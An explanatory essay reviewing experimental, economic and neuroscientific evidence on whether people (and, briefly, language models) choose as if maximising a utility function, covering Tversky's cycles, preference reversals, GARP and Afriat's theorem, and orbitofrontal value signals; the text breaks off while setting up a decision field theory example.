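A reliable cycle in someone's choices would be stronger evidence against a utility function than any Allais pattern, because it would rule out even an ordinal utility function over the gambles. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to find conditions that reliably produce such cycles, not to determine whether people's preferences are transitive in general.

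He used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to ignore the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and choose the bigger prize. They would then choose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. But the difference in chances between a and e was easy to see, so they would choose e over a.

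He called this rule a *lexicographic semiorder*. An employer follows a rule like it if she hires the applicant with the higher intelligence test score when the scores differ by more than three points, and the more experienced applicant otherwise. This can be sensible when the scores are unreliable, but it can also lead her to prefer applicant A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of the pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. The first participant chose a over b 15 times, b over c 17 times, c over d 16 times and d over e 17 times, but chose e over a 17 times. The majority choices of six of the eight contained at least one cycle, and by Tversky's test the result was statistically significant for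 five. When he explained transitivity to the participants afterwards, they were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

### Preferences that vary from moment to moment

Tversky counted a participant as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that this definition can produce a cycle even when the participant's preferences contain none.

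They imagine a student who offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places each time. She takes the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two thirds of the time. Her choices look circular, but she has always picked the place closer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in three different buildings:

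| Day | Nearest | Next | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

Her ranking is transitive every day. The cycle appears only when one adds up her choices across days, just as majority votes can form a cycle when every voter has a consistent ranking. A commenter on *Humans don't generally have utility functions* similarly suggested building a sometimes irrational agent out of a committee of perfectly rational ones that draw lots to decide who is in charge.

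A *random-utility model* makes this precise. Each time the person chooses, a utility function is drawn at random from some distribution, and she picks the option to which that function gives the higher number. Regenwetter and colleagues assume nothing about the distribution except that every ranking it produces is transitive and has no ties, and they call this a mixture model.

Such a model still limits what she can do. Write P(x,y) for the probability that she chooses x over y. For any three options, the model requires the *triangle inequality*:

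P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1.

To see why, suppose another adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, and the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time. At most 10% of her rankings can reverse each preference, so at least 80% satisfy both and, by transitivity, put the alumni centre above the coffee shop. If she chooses the alumni centre over the coffee shop only 70% of the time, the left side is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, and no mixture of transitive rankings can produce her choices. Yet her majority choices aren't circular, so she meets Tversky's criterion, which the first adviser violates.

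The choices of Tversky's first participant seem much less strange if the participant's preferences were transitive but shifted. Any transitive ranking that puts e above a must reverse at least one of the four neighbouring pairs. The participant went against the usual choice in those pairs 5, 3, 4 and 3 times out of 20, or 15 times in total. Shifting preferences could therefore explain choosing e over a up to 15 times in 20. The participant did so 17 times, and the difference of two could easily be chance.

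Regenwetter and colleagues used a test designed for this model and found a significant violation in only one of Tversky's eight participants, all of whom he had picked because they seemed prone to cycles. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had shown in 1985 that Tversky's own test used the wrong statistical distribution, and that with the right one only one participant's cycle was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's study over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction.

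They also examined 107 sets of pooled choices from other studies. Twelve broke the model's constraints, four of them significantly, about as many as chance would produce. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, who chose between updated versions of Tversky's gambles, a second set of cash gambles with equal average winnings, and gambles for prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. Only one student broke the constraints significantly, and did so in both sets of cash gambles.

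If they are right, Tversky's data give little reason to think that a person's preferences are circular at any one moment. But this doesn't mean that anyone has a single utility function over the gambles. With a fixed function, a participant would choose the same gamble all 20 times, unless the two had equal utility or the participant made mistakes. In the mixture model, the participant has many utility functions, and the one that determines the choice changes from trial to trial. The adviser has one stable function, but it is over distances from her classroom, not over meeting places.

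### Criticism of the test

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence for cycles was weak but thought that the new test could miss real ones. Suppose someone answers all three questions about A, B and C in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. In the other 34 she makes the opposite three choices. Her choices are circular in every round, but the totals satisfy the triangle inequality, because 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98, which is below 1. A mixture of transitive rankings can give almost the same totals. Only a record of which answers occurred together would distinguish the two, and Tversky's data no longer exist in a form that shows this.

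The test also assumes that each choice is independent of the others, as if the participant drew a new ranking every time. Birnbaum checked this in Regenwetter and colleagues' data. For 15 of the 18 students, choices were more alike in rounds close together than in rounds far apart, so their preferences seem to have drifted slowly.

He prefers a *true and error model*, in which a person has fixed preferences within a round but sometimes makes mistakes in reporting them. Researchers can estimate the rate of mistakes by asking the same question twice in a round. If mistakes happen with probability e, the two answers will differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so answers that differ 18% of the time imply a 10% rate of mistakes. In 2007, Birnbaum and Gutierrez used this method on 327 people who chose between versions of Tversky's gambles, and estimated that about 1% had truly circular preferences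 over the three gambles they analysed.

Birnbaum suspects that a few of Tversky's participants really did choose in cycles, but he doubts that they were following a lexicographic semiorder. Under that rule, changing a probability that both options share would not change the choice. But 95% of people preferred a 5% chance of $4.25 (otherwise $3.25) to a 5% chance of $7.25 (otherwise $1.25), and only 7% did when both chances were 95%. He thinks it more likely that two nearly equal discs looked the same to participants. If so, the cycles came from the limits of people's eyesight and are weak evidence about what they value.

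Later studies have not settled how common cycles are. *Risky decision making*, from 2016, lists three attempts that did not reproduce Tversky's pattern. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor reviewed six replications and found that many individuals had circular majority choices of the kind Tversky predicted. Both conclusions can be true, because circular majorities can come from shifting preferences.

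Gambles of a different type may work better. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, based theirs on a mathematical oddity that one can see in these three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes:

- A pays $2, $4 or $9.
- B pays $1, $6 or $8.
- C pays $3, $5 or $7.

If one draws a prize from each of two lotteries, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. Anyone who always picks the lottery that is likelier to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna found that for some of their lotteries a cycle was the most common pattern, even after they considered explanations in which people have transitive preferences but choose with some randomness. This is better evidence than Tversky's against an ordinal utility function over gambles, though they designed the lotteries to produce cycles.

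### Preference reversals

People also contradict themselves when they answer two different questions about the same gambles. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs like this:

- The P bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The $ bet gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

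Both bets are worth about $3.95 on average. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair. About an hour later, they stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet if they owned it. They chose the P bet about half the time. When they did, they asked more for the $ bet in 83% of cases, and 127 of the 173 did so every time. The opposite reversal was rare. The students felt just as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about the others, so indifference doesn't explain the result.

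In a second experiment, students stated the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would accept. The reversal rate fell to 51%, and the opposite reversal became more common, at 27%. In a third, 14 students played for real money after long instructions, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before they gave their final ones. They still reversed 56% of the time when they had chosen the P bet.

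Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who have to name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, but not by enough. People who choose between two bets have no such starting point. The second experiment supports their explanation. Across its 49 pairs of bets, the size of the possible losses affected which bet people chose but not which they priced higher, and the size of the possible winnings did the opposite.

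The economists David Grether and Charles Plott hoped to show that the effect came from flaws in the psychologists' experiments. Their 1979 paper, *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, listed possible explanations, including weak incentives, indifference, and participants' suspicion of experimenters who were psychologists. They then designed experiments to rule these out. Participants who chose the P bet reversed their preference 56% of the time when nothing depended on their answers, and 70% of the time when they played for real money. Grether and Plott concluded that, at face value, the data suggested that people don't optimise anything, even when they make very simple choices.

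Preference reversals do not by themselves show that people have circular preferences. Charles Holt pointed out in 1986 that these experiments usually pay out on one answer chosen at random, which reveals a person's preferences only if she satisfies independence. Someone who violates independence could therefore reverse without having circular preferences. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman also asked people to choose between each bet and a sure amount that lay between the prices they had put on the two bets. Most of those who had reversed turned down the $ bet for a sum smaller than the price they had put on it. By this measure, about two thirds of the reversals came from overpricing the $ bet alone, and only about a tenth from circular choices.

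Experience can also reduce the effect. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Cox and Grether had people bid for the bets in an auction and told them the results after each round. At first people showed the usual reversals, but after five rounds their bids mostly agreed with their choices.

Reversals count against a utility function over gambles and sums of money that stays the same whether a person is pricing bets or choosing between them. If her price for a bet is the sum she finds just as good as the bet, she ranks the $ bet above the P bet when pricing and below it when choosing. Reversals also count against one version of the claim that the brain computes a utility function, which says that it computes a single number for each bet and uses that number for both pricing and choosing. The brain could still compute a utility for only one of these tasks, or different numbers for each task.

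### Machine learning and large sets of choices

Each of these experiments used gambles that the researchers picked to expose a particular flaw. Joshua Peterson and colleagues avoided this in a 2021 study in *Science* by collecting people's choices online for nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles. They trained neural networks to predict what share of people would pick each gamble, and restricted some networks to a particular theory. A network restricted to expected utility, for instance, could learn any utility function for money but had to weight the outcomes by their true probabilities.

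Networks that could distort the probabilities, as in prospect theory, predicted choices better than those restricted to expected utility. Networks that could also change the value of a gamble depending on the other gamble did better still. The team then built a simpler model that performed nearly as well. It switches between two utility functions and two ways of distorting probabilities, depending on the pair of gambles.

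The networks predicted choices better when they let one gamble affect the value of the other, which is evidence against any utility function over gambles, not just expected utility. It is weaker evidence about individuals, because the networks predicted the choices of groups, and a group of people with different stable preferences can look like one person with unstable ones. In 2024, Thomas, Straub and colleagues found that the online participants had chosen more randomly than people in laboratories, often picking gambles that were plainly worse. A network trained on laboratory data predicted the online choices much better once the researchers added random error to it.

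Random error can't be the whole explanation, though. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that people also deviate from expected utility in systematic ways, such as misjudging very high and very low probabilities, and that prospect theory describes these deviations better.

### Utility over histories

None of these experiments could have ruled out a utility function over histories. An experiment would have to show that the same option must be assigned two different utilities. This can happen with gambles, because a participant can face the same gamble many times. But a history includes the question, the alternatives and everything that came before, so no participant faces the same history twice.

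A utility function over histories can fit the student who chooses the P bet over the $ bet and then asks $4 for the P bet and $7 for the $ bet. If it assigns 1 to each of those answers when she is asked the corresponding question, and 0 to every other answer, she maximises it throughout. The same works for Tversky's first participant, who chose a over b 15 times and b over a 5 times, since taking b on the fourth occasion and taking a on the fifth belong to different histories. Asking the question another 20 times wouldn't rule out such a function, because each new trial adds to the history.

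## Tests of consistency in spending decisions

Economists can also look for a utility function in what a person buys as prices change. Each purchase is a choice from the huge number of ways she could spend the same money. The test is about utility over outcomes, which here are baskets of goods.

### The generalised axiom of revealed preference

Suppose a woman spends £20 a week on jam and peanut butter. The numbers below are scaled up from an example in Echenique (2021), *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*.

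| Week | Jam, per jar | Peanut butter, per jar | She buys | The other week's basket would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 | £2 | 4 jam, 8 peanut butter | £10 |
| 2 | £2 | £1 | 10 jam | £16 |

In week 1 she could have bought ten jars of jam for £10, with £10 left for more food. If she always prefers more food to less, she must prefer the mixed basket to ten jars of jam. In week 2 she could have bought the mixed basket for £16, with £4 left over, so she must prefer ten jars of jam to the mixed basket. No utility function that always increases with more food fits both purchases.

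Economists say that a shopper *reveals a preference* for the basket she buys over any other that she could have afforded. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938. If she buys A when she could afford B, and buys B when she could afford C, she also reveals a preference for A over C, through a chain. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, requires that if she reveals a preference for A over C, directly or through a chain, she never buys C when A would have cost less.

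The assumption that she prefers more is necessary. A function that gives every basket the same utility would fit any purchases at all.

### Afriat's theorem

A shopper who has a fixed utility function and always prefers more will satisfy GARP. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the converse, that if a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP, some utility function fits them. That function can be continuous, higher for baskets that contain more, and concave (so that a mixture of two equally good baskets is at least as good as either). If the purchases violate GARP, no utility function fits them, even if we require only that for every basket there is a slightly different one the shopper would like better. Afriat's theorem needs only a list of prices and purchases, whereas the representation theorems for full preference relations need the shopper's ranking of every pair of options.

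The proof shows how to build the function. Suppose the woman had bought 10 jars of jam and 5 of peanut butter in week 1, and 5 of jam and 10 of peanut butter in week 2. Each basket would have cost £25 in the other week, so she couldn't have afforded it, and GARP holds. Write j and b for the numbers of jars of jam and peanut butter. One function that fits is the cost of a basket at week 1's prices or at week 2's, whichever is smaller:

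u(j, b) = the smaller of j + 2b and 2j + b.

In week 1 she can't spend more than £20, so j + 2b is at most 20 and no basket she can afford has a utility above 20. The basket she bought has a utility of exactly 20. The same reasoning applies to week 2. For longer lists of purchases, Afriat's construction also multiplies each week's cost by some positive number and adds a constant. Suitable numbers exist whenever the purchases satisfy GARP.

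Other functions fit these two purchases too, including j × b. We can use the theorem to test whether she could have a utility function over baskets, but not to identify which one.

### The critical cost efficiency index

Most people who make dozens of choices break GARP at least once, so economists measure how badly they break it. The usual measure is Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index*. It counts a basket as affordable only if it would have cost no more than some fraction e of what the person spent. As e falls, fewer baskets count as affordable, and contradictions disappear. The index is the highest e below which no contradictions remain.

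In the first example, ten jars of jam would have cost half of what she spent in week 1, and the mixed basket would have cost 80% of what she spent in week 2. Once e drops below 0.8, the mixed basket no longer counts as affordable in week 2 and the contradiction disappears, so her score is 0.8.

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, explain what it means for a consumer to score 0.9. Under some well-behaved utility function, she could never have saved materially more than 10% on a purchase and been just as well off. But under any such function, she could have saved about 10% or more on at least one purchase. The score therefore depends on her worst contradictions, not her average consistency.

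Many papers describe a score of 0.8 as "wasting" 20% of one's income. Echenique objects that waste has to be measured against some goal, and no utility function fits the woman's choices exactly. If her goal was just to get the same two baskets, she could have swapped the weeks she bought them in and paid £26 instead of £40, a saving of 35%. He recommends Polisson and Quah's wording, which avoids this problem.

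Echenique also objects to using the index to rank people. In one of his examples, two shoppers each have two sets of tastes. Alice follows one set in nine purchases out of ten, while Bob switches between his two sets with every purchase. Echenique gives prices at which both score 0.8, even though Alice seems much more consistent. In another example, the shopper whose tastes change more gets the higher score. There is also no natural pass mark, and Hal Varian suggested 0.95 for what he called "sentimental reasons".

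These are good reasons not to infer much from a gap of a few points between two people's scores. They matter less for whether people have utility functions over outcomes at all, because a score well below 1 still means that no well-behaved function closely fits the person's choices.

### How consistent people are

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between a blue account and a red one. More points in one account meant fewer in the other, at a rate that changed every round. In an example from the instructions, a participant could have 20 blue points and 41 red, or 55.4 blue and 17.6 red. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid out either the blue or the red account, with equal probability.

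The average score was 0.881 and the median was 0.930. About 23% of participants never broke GARP, and 45% scored above 0.95. People under 35 averaged 0.920, compared with 0.843 for people 65 and over. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, even among people with similar incomes and education.

A score of 0.881 means little until we know what someone with no preferences would score. Some sets of budgets make inconsistency hard or impossible to detect. If a shopper's income rises while prices stay the same, she can't break GARP as long as she spends all her money, because she could never have afforded the later baskets earlier. A test has *power* if it is likely to detect inconsistent people. Economists usually check this by simulating people who choose at random, a method Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987. Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000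 such people, who all broke GARP and averaged 0.659. Only about 5% of them scored above 0.925, compared with more than half of the real participants.

So most of the Dutch participants weren't choosing at random, but a high score doesn't rule out strange behaviour. Someone who puts every point in the blue account, even when red points are cheaper, gets a perfect 1, since these choices maximise the number of blue points. Yet the two accounts were equally likely to pay out, so 20 blue points and 41 red is the same gamble as 41 blue and 20 red, and a utility function over gambles has to give both the same number. To test whether participants' choices fitted such a function, Choi and colleagues added a copy of every choice with the colours swapped and recalculated the scores. The average fell to 0.733. The participants came much closer to having a utility function over pairs of coloured accounts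 than to having one over gambles.

### Which axioms fail

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Allais*, extended this to three accounts, each with a one-in-three chance of paying out, and gave each person 50 choices. They calculated three scores for each participant, the first of which was the ordinary index. The second also required that the utility function never rank a plainly worse gamble higher, meaning one with no better chance of reaching any amount and a lower chance of reaching some. The third required expected utility.

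| What has to fit the choices | Perfect fit | Score above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| A utility function over amounts in the three accounts | 16.1% | 63.1% |
| One that also never prefers a plainly worse gamble | none | 28.0% |
| Expected utility | none | 16.1% |

At the 0.95 mark, 72% of participants failed the second test, and only another 12% passed it but failed the third. The Allais choices violate independence, but for 85% of participants, the more basic conditions accounted for more of the departure from expected utility than independence did. A theory that weakens only independence, such as Buchak's, can't explain most of what these people did. Echenique, Imai and Saito also found many people in three large experiments whose choices fit a utility function but not expected utility.

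Using three accounts also let Dembo and colleagues check for circular preferences. With only two goods, anyone who breaks GARP must contradict herself in some pair of choices, as the woman with the jam did. With three, she could make a cycle of three or more choices in which no two contradict each other. We would expect such cycles from someone who has a definite preference between any two options but whose preferences run in a circle. Dembo and colleagues found that everyone who broke GARP had also contradicted themselves in some pair of choices. Circular preferences of the kind Tversky looked for can't produce such pairs, so they don't explain these results, but mistakes or preferences that change between rounds might.

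*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, analysed 154 people who knew the chance of only one of the three accounts. They were about as consistent as the people who knew all three. Thirteen per cent never broke GARP, and nobody fitted expected utility perfectly. Only 29% scored above 0.9 for expected utility. The figure rises to 50% if each person is matched with the better of two looser theories, one of which allows for a dislike of unknown odds. The participants split almost evenly between these two theories, so no single theory described them all.

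### In the supermarket

The evidence so far comes from people moving points around a screen. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, compared consistency in an experiment with consistency in real shopping. They used two years of monthly data on meat and vegetable purchases by 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain, and had the same customers make 22 choices between two accounts that were equally likely to pay out.

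The average consistency scores were almost identical, 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. But people who were consistent in one were no more likely to be consistent in the other. When the researchers gave 302 other customers three tasks on a screen, about risk, sharing money and buying food, the scores correlated at between 0.25 and 0.41. If there is a general ability to choose consistently, it doesn't seem to carry over from on-screen tasks to supermarket shopping.

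The supermarket score is also less impressive than it looks. Simulated shoppers who split their money completely at random rarely scored above 0.9, but they swung between buying nearly all meat and nearly all vegetables, which real households don't do. Chen and colleagues therefore also used a harder comparison. They shuffled each person's own spending shares between months and tested whether the real order was more consistent than at least 95% of the shuffled ones. 77% of people passed in the experiment, but only 23% in the supermarket.

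This comparison may be unfair to some shoppers. If someone spends about 60% of her food money on meat every month, shuffling will barely change her data, even though one of the standard utility functions predicts a fixed share. But the comparison still shows that the supermarket average of 0.946 is weak evidence that shoppers are maximising anything.

Some of the inconsistency had recognisable causes. Customers had different tastes in spring than in autumn and winter, leaning more towards vegetables, and different tastes when buying at a discount than at full price. A defender of utility functions could reasonably add the season to the description of the basket, since spring vegetables are fresher. Adding the discount is harder to justify, because a discounted cabbage is the same as a full-price one.

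A high score also doesn't show that a person is computing a utility. Someone who always puts equal amounts in both accounts scores 1 without comparing any options. When the two prices were similar, about a quarter of the 302 customers put nearly equal amounts in both accounts in the risk task, and about a quarter did so in the sharing task, though they were often not the same people. Chen and colleagues cite 2024 work by Geoffroy de Clippel and others, who found that people with consistent choices often follow simple rules that mimic a utility function.

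### Language models

Researchers have started giving the same tests to language models, which can answer thousands of budget questions cheaply. It is difficult to decide what counts as a single agent, since the same model can answer as a cautious pensioner or as a stockbroker. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) suggests giving the model one fixed role for each batch of questions. Andrews also proposes using the tests in training, with a penalty equal to 1 minus the efficiency index. Nobody would have to supply correct answers, because GARP can be checked from the model's choices alone. But as Andrews points out, a model could pass every such test and still have terrible goals.

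An early study by Yiting Chen and three of the supermarket researchers (2023) gave GPT-3.5 choices about risk, time, sharing and food. Its average consistency scores were above 0.997, higher than those of people in similar experiments. The test used only two goods and few budgets, so a harder one might have found more inconsistency. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared four families of models with people. GPT and DeepSeek were more consistent than people in choices about both risk and sharing, while Llama was less consistent than people about risk.

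Such scores vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the questions, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Andrews reports that a 2025 study by Wen found that telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made it considerably less consistent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats the raw scores that a model assigns to the options on a menu as their utilities. By that measure, every model tested preferred more to less, and their preferences were highly transitive. The study treats being unaffected by economically irrelevant features of the question as a separate requirement.

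Results on the axioms for gambles are more mixed. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) tested models on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and found widespread violations, though fewer when models did more reasoning before they answered. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) fitted utilities to models' choices between outcomes. They found that larger models mostly satisfied the expected utility axioms, and that some of the fitted utilities implied unappealing goals. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) then stress-tested models and found a good deal of incoherence, so Andrews regards the strength of the earlier finding as contested. One can fit utilities to almost any set of choices by allowing for random error, so fitted utilities should be judged by how well they predict the model's next choices, including when the question is reworded.

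Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), whom Andrews also cites, trained a forecasting model on invented purchases that all satisfied GARP. This training substantially improved the model's predictions of real consumers' choices, which would be surprising if GARP described people's spending poorly.

### What counts as the same good

These tests only work because economists treat jam in week 1 and jam in week 2 as the same good. If they were different goods, the woman could never have bought one week's basket in the other week, and any purchases would satisfy GARP. A utility function over histories can treat them as different goods, so her shopping can't rule one out. But her two trips to the shop were enough to show that she had no utility function over baskets of jam and peanut butter alone. By the same standard, 77% of the Dutch adults had no utility function over the two accounts under which more money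 was always better, though half of all the participants either had one or came within about 7% of having one.

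## Evidence from the brain and from models of deliberation

Neuroscientists have looked for signs that the brain computes a utility, which they call *value*, for each option and uses it to choose. According to the *common currency* hypothesis, a single scale of value covers food, money, safety and everything else.

Milton Friedman compared the people in economic models to an expert billiards player, who makes his shots as if he had worked out the geometry, although he hasn't. Brain research can show how people produce their choices, but whether some utility function fits those choices depends only on what they choose.

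### Neurons that track the value of juice

The best-known evidence that brains compute values comes from a 2006 study by Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad. They offered monkeys two juices in varying amounts and recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. The monkeys' choices gave an exchange rate between the juices. In an example from Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007), a monkey that is equally likely to choose one portion of grape juice or three of apple values grape three times as much.

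In *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011) describe three groups of neurons from that study. The activity of *offer value* cells varied with the value of one particular juice on offer, whether or not the monkey chose it. The activity of *chosen value* cells varied with the value of the juice the monkey chose, and that of *taste* cells depended only on which juice it chose. For the monkey in the example, a chosen value cell should respond equally to one portion of grape and three of apple, although they differ in both taste and amount. The side of the screen on which a juice appeared did not affect the cells' activity.

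Padoa-Schioppa and Assad later found that a cell's response to apple juice didn't depend on which juice was the alternative. A brain that gives each juice a fixed number and picks the highest can't choose in a cycle, so Padoa-Schioppa and Cai think such fixed values may explain why people's choices are usually transitive. They also cite a study in which patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex broke transitivity more often than healthy people when choosing between foods.

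Human brain scans support the same conclusion. According to *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023), activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and neighbouring areas reflects the value of money, tastes, smells, attractive faces and natural scenes. In one study, this activity tracked the rate at which people traded money for a look at attractive faces.

### Changing choices with an electrode

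A signal can track value without affecting what the animal does. To test whether these signals affect choices, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) passed electric currents through the orbitofrontal cortex while monkeys chose between juices (*Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*).

In the first experiment, the monkeys saw two offers, one after the other. A strong current during either offer made them favour the other. The current seems to have disrupted the valuation of whichever juice was on the screen.

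The second experiment presented both offers at once and used a weaker current. It relied on the known tendency of the cells to adjust to the range of values on offer. If the apple offers are worth 0 to 10 units and the grape offers 0 to 5, apple cells and grape cells use the same range of firing rates, so one extra spike represents twice as much value in an apple cell as in a grape cell. A weak current that adds a few spikes to every cell should therefore raise the value of apple more than the value of grape and make the monkey choose apple more often. Over 97 sessions with two monkeys, the current shifted choices towards the juice with the wider range, and the shift grew with the difference between the ranges.

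This is the best evidence so far that the numbers in these cells help produce choices, because general disruption wouldn't favour the juice with the wider range. But it comes from highly trained animals choosing between two drinks.

Experiments on rodents are harder to reconcile. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) switched off part of the orbitofrontal cortex, and the animals' choices between juices became erratic. Switching off a different part in rats had no such effect, according to *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018). The brain may also not keep values in a single place. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) lists value signals in three other brain regions and notes that interfering with any of them also affects choices.

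### The case against a common currency

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain may not compute values in many of the experiments that seem to show that it does. They define a value as a single number that an option has in its own right, on a scale that covers every kind of good. They accept that people can work out such a number when they need to, but doubt that people usually choose that way.

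One problem is that many other things vary with value. A monkey pays more attention to a large reward, moves towards it more vigorously and learns more from it, and all of these affect activity in the same regions. The cells might also register only which option is present. In an experiment with three juices, some such cells would by chance respond most to the best juice and least to the worst, and others would do the reverse. Some cells in the region do become less active as value rises, and most show no relation to value.

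Hayden and Niv propose a test in which a monkey sees two pictures together, each promising 0.1 ml of juice, and at another time sees a different picture that promises 0.2 ml. Brain cells that register value should respond equally to the pair and to the single picture, but cells that register which picture is present should not, because the monkey has never seen that pair. The test is fair even if a monkey values the second 0.1 ml less than the first, since it gets 0.2 ml either way. As far as Hayden and Niv knew, nobody had tried it.

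They also point to a 1999 study by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, in which cells responded to the same reward weakly when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse. If the signal already reflects a comparison, it can't be the input to that comparison. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai had attributed this result to the cells adjusting to the range of rewards on offer. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) gives their explanation some support. Changing the range didn't change monkeys' preferences, which suggests that the brain corrects for the adjustment before it chooses.

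Their most difficult objection is about measurement. Scientists infer value from choices, but some training makes people choose an item more often just by drawing their attention to it. This training also changes activity in the orbitofrontal cortex. To show that a neuron tracks value rather than preference, scientists would have to find a case where the two differ, but nobody has a way to measure value without relying on choices.

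### Choosing without values

Hayden and Niv also describe ways to choose well without computing values. A swarm of bees looking for a nest, for example, sends out scouts. Sites differ in about 20 ways that matter to bees, but each scout checks only three or four of them, and only roughly. If the site seems good enough, the scout advertises it to the swarm. The sites compete for supporters until one wins. A scientist who recorded the bees' signals would find them correlated with the sites' quality, although no bee had computed any site's overall value.

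An animal can also learn what to do without learning what each action is worth. In an *actor-critic* algorithm, one part (the critic) predicts how much reward to expect in a situation. When an action turns out better than predicted, the other part (the actor) becomes more likely to repeat it. Suppose four levers give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0, so that it always pulls the third lever. No lever gives more juice, but the weights don't show that the fourth gives just as much or that the second gives more than the first.

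Some human behaviour fits this kind of learning. In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options won rewards more often, and which of two others led to losses less often. Later they had to choose between the worse of the two winning options and the better of the two losing ones. They tended to choose the losing one, which had been the right choice in its own pair. This is strong evidence against a single scale of value for all four options, but a brain that computed values relative to the alternatives would make the same mistake.

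### Replies since 2024

Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, replies that the actor-critic method does use value, but during learning. Each change to the weights depends on how much reward followed, and that reward has to be a single number for food and safety to count towards the same total.

This is right about learning, but accepting it means accepting much of what Hayden and Niv argue about choice. A chess program trained by scoring positions no longer computes a utility when it plays from a fixed table of moves.

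Sripada makes a similar argument about rules of thumb, such as comparing flats on price alone unless the prices are close. He accepts that someone who uses this rule doesn't work out the overall value of each flat. But they still have to pick a rule. In a model by Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths, people learn which rule is worth its time and effort for each kind of problem. This model predicted people's behaviour better than three simpler models. Even if it is correct, it assigns numbers to ways of choosing, not to flats.

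Other recent work questions whether the orbitofrontal cortex mainly represents value. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (Barack, 2025) contrasts the value theory with one in which the region stores a map of the task, including which rule currently applies. Monkeys with damage there can still learn which objects bring food, which is odd if the brain stores values there. But after eating their fill of a favourite food, they keep choosing the object that brings it, while healthy monkeys switch. The map theory also has trouble explaining why monkeys with extensive damage to the region can still follow a strategy that nothing on the screen reveals. One compromise is that the region updates the values of the places on the map.

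The brain may also use both general and specialised scales of value. *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex* (2024) distinguishes value signals specific to one sense, such as hearing, from signals common to several. If the brain does use both kinds of scale, finding a common one wouldn't show that every choice depends on it.

### Decision field theory

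Even if the brain computes utilities, it still has to turn them into a choice. Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published *decision field theory*, which describes how this might work, in 1993. Sotala based his case against human utility functions on it. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* builds the theory up from expected utility in seven stages.

Suppose a stallholder has to decide whether to sell tea or ice cream at a fair. With the payoffs from Sotala's post, her utilities are:

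| | Cold day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | 200 | −200 |
| Ice cream | −500 | 500 |

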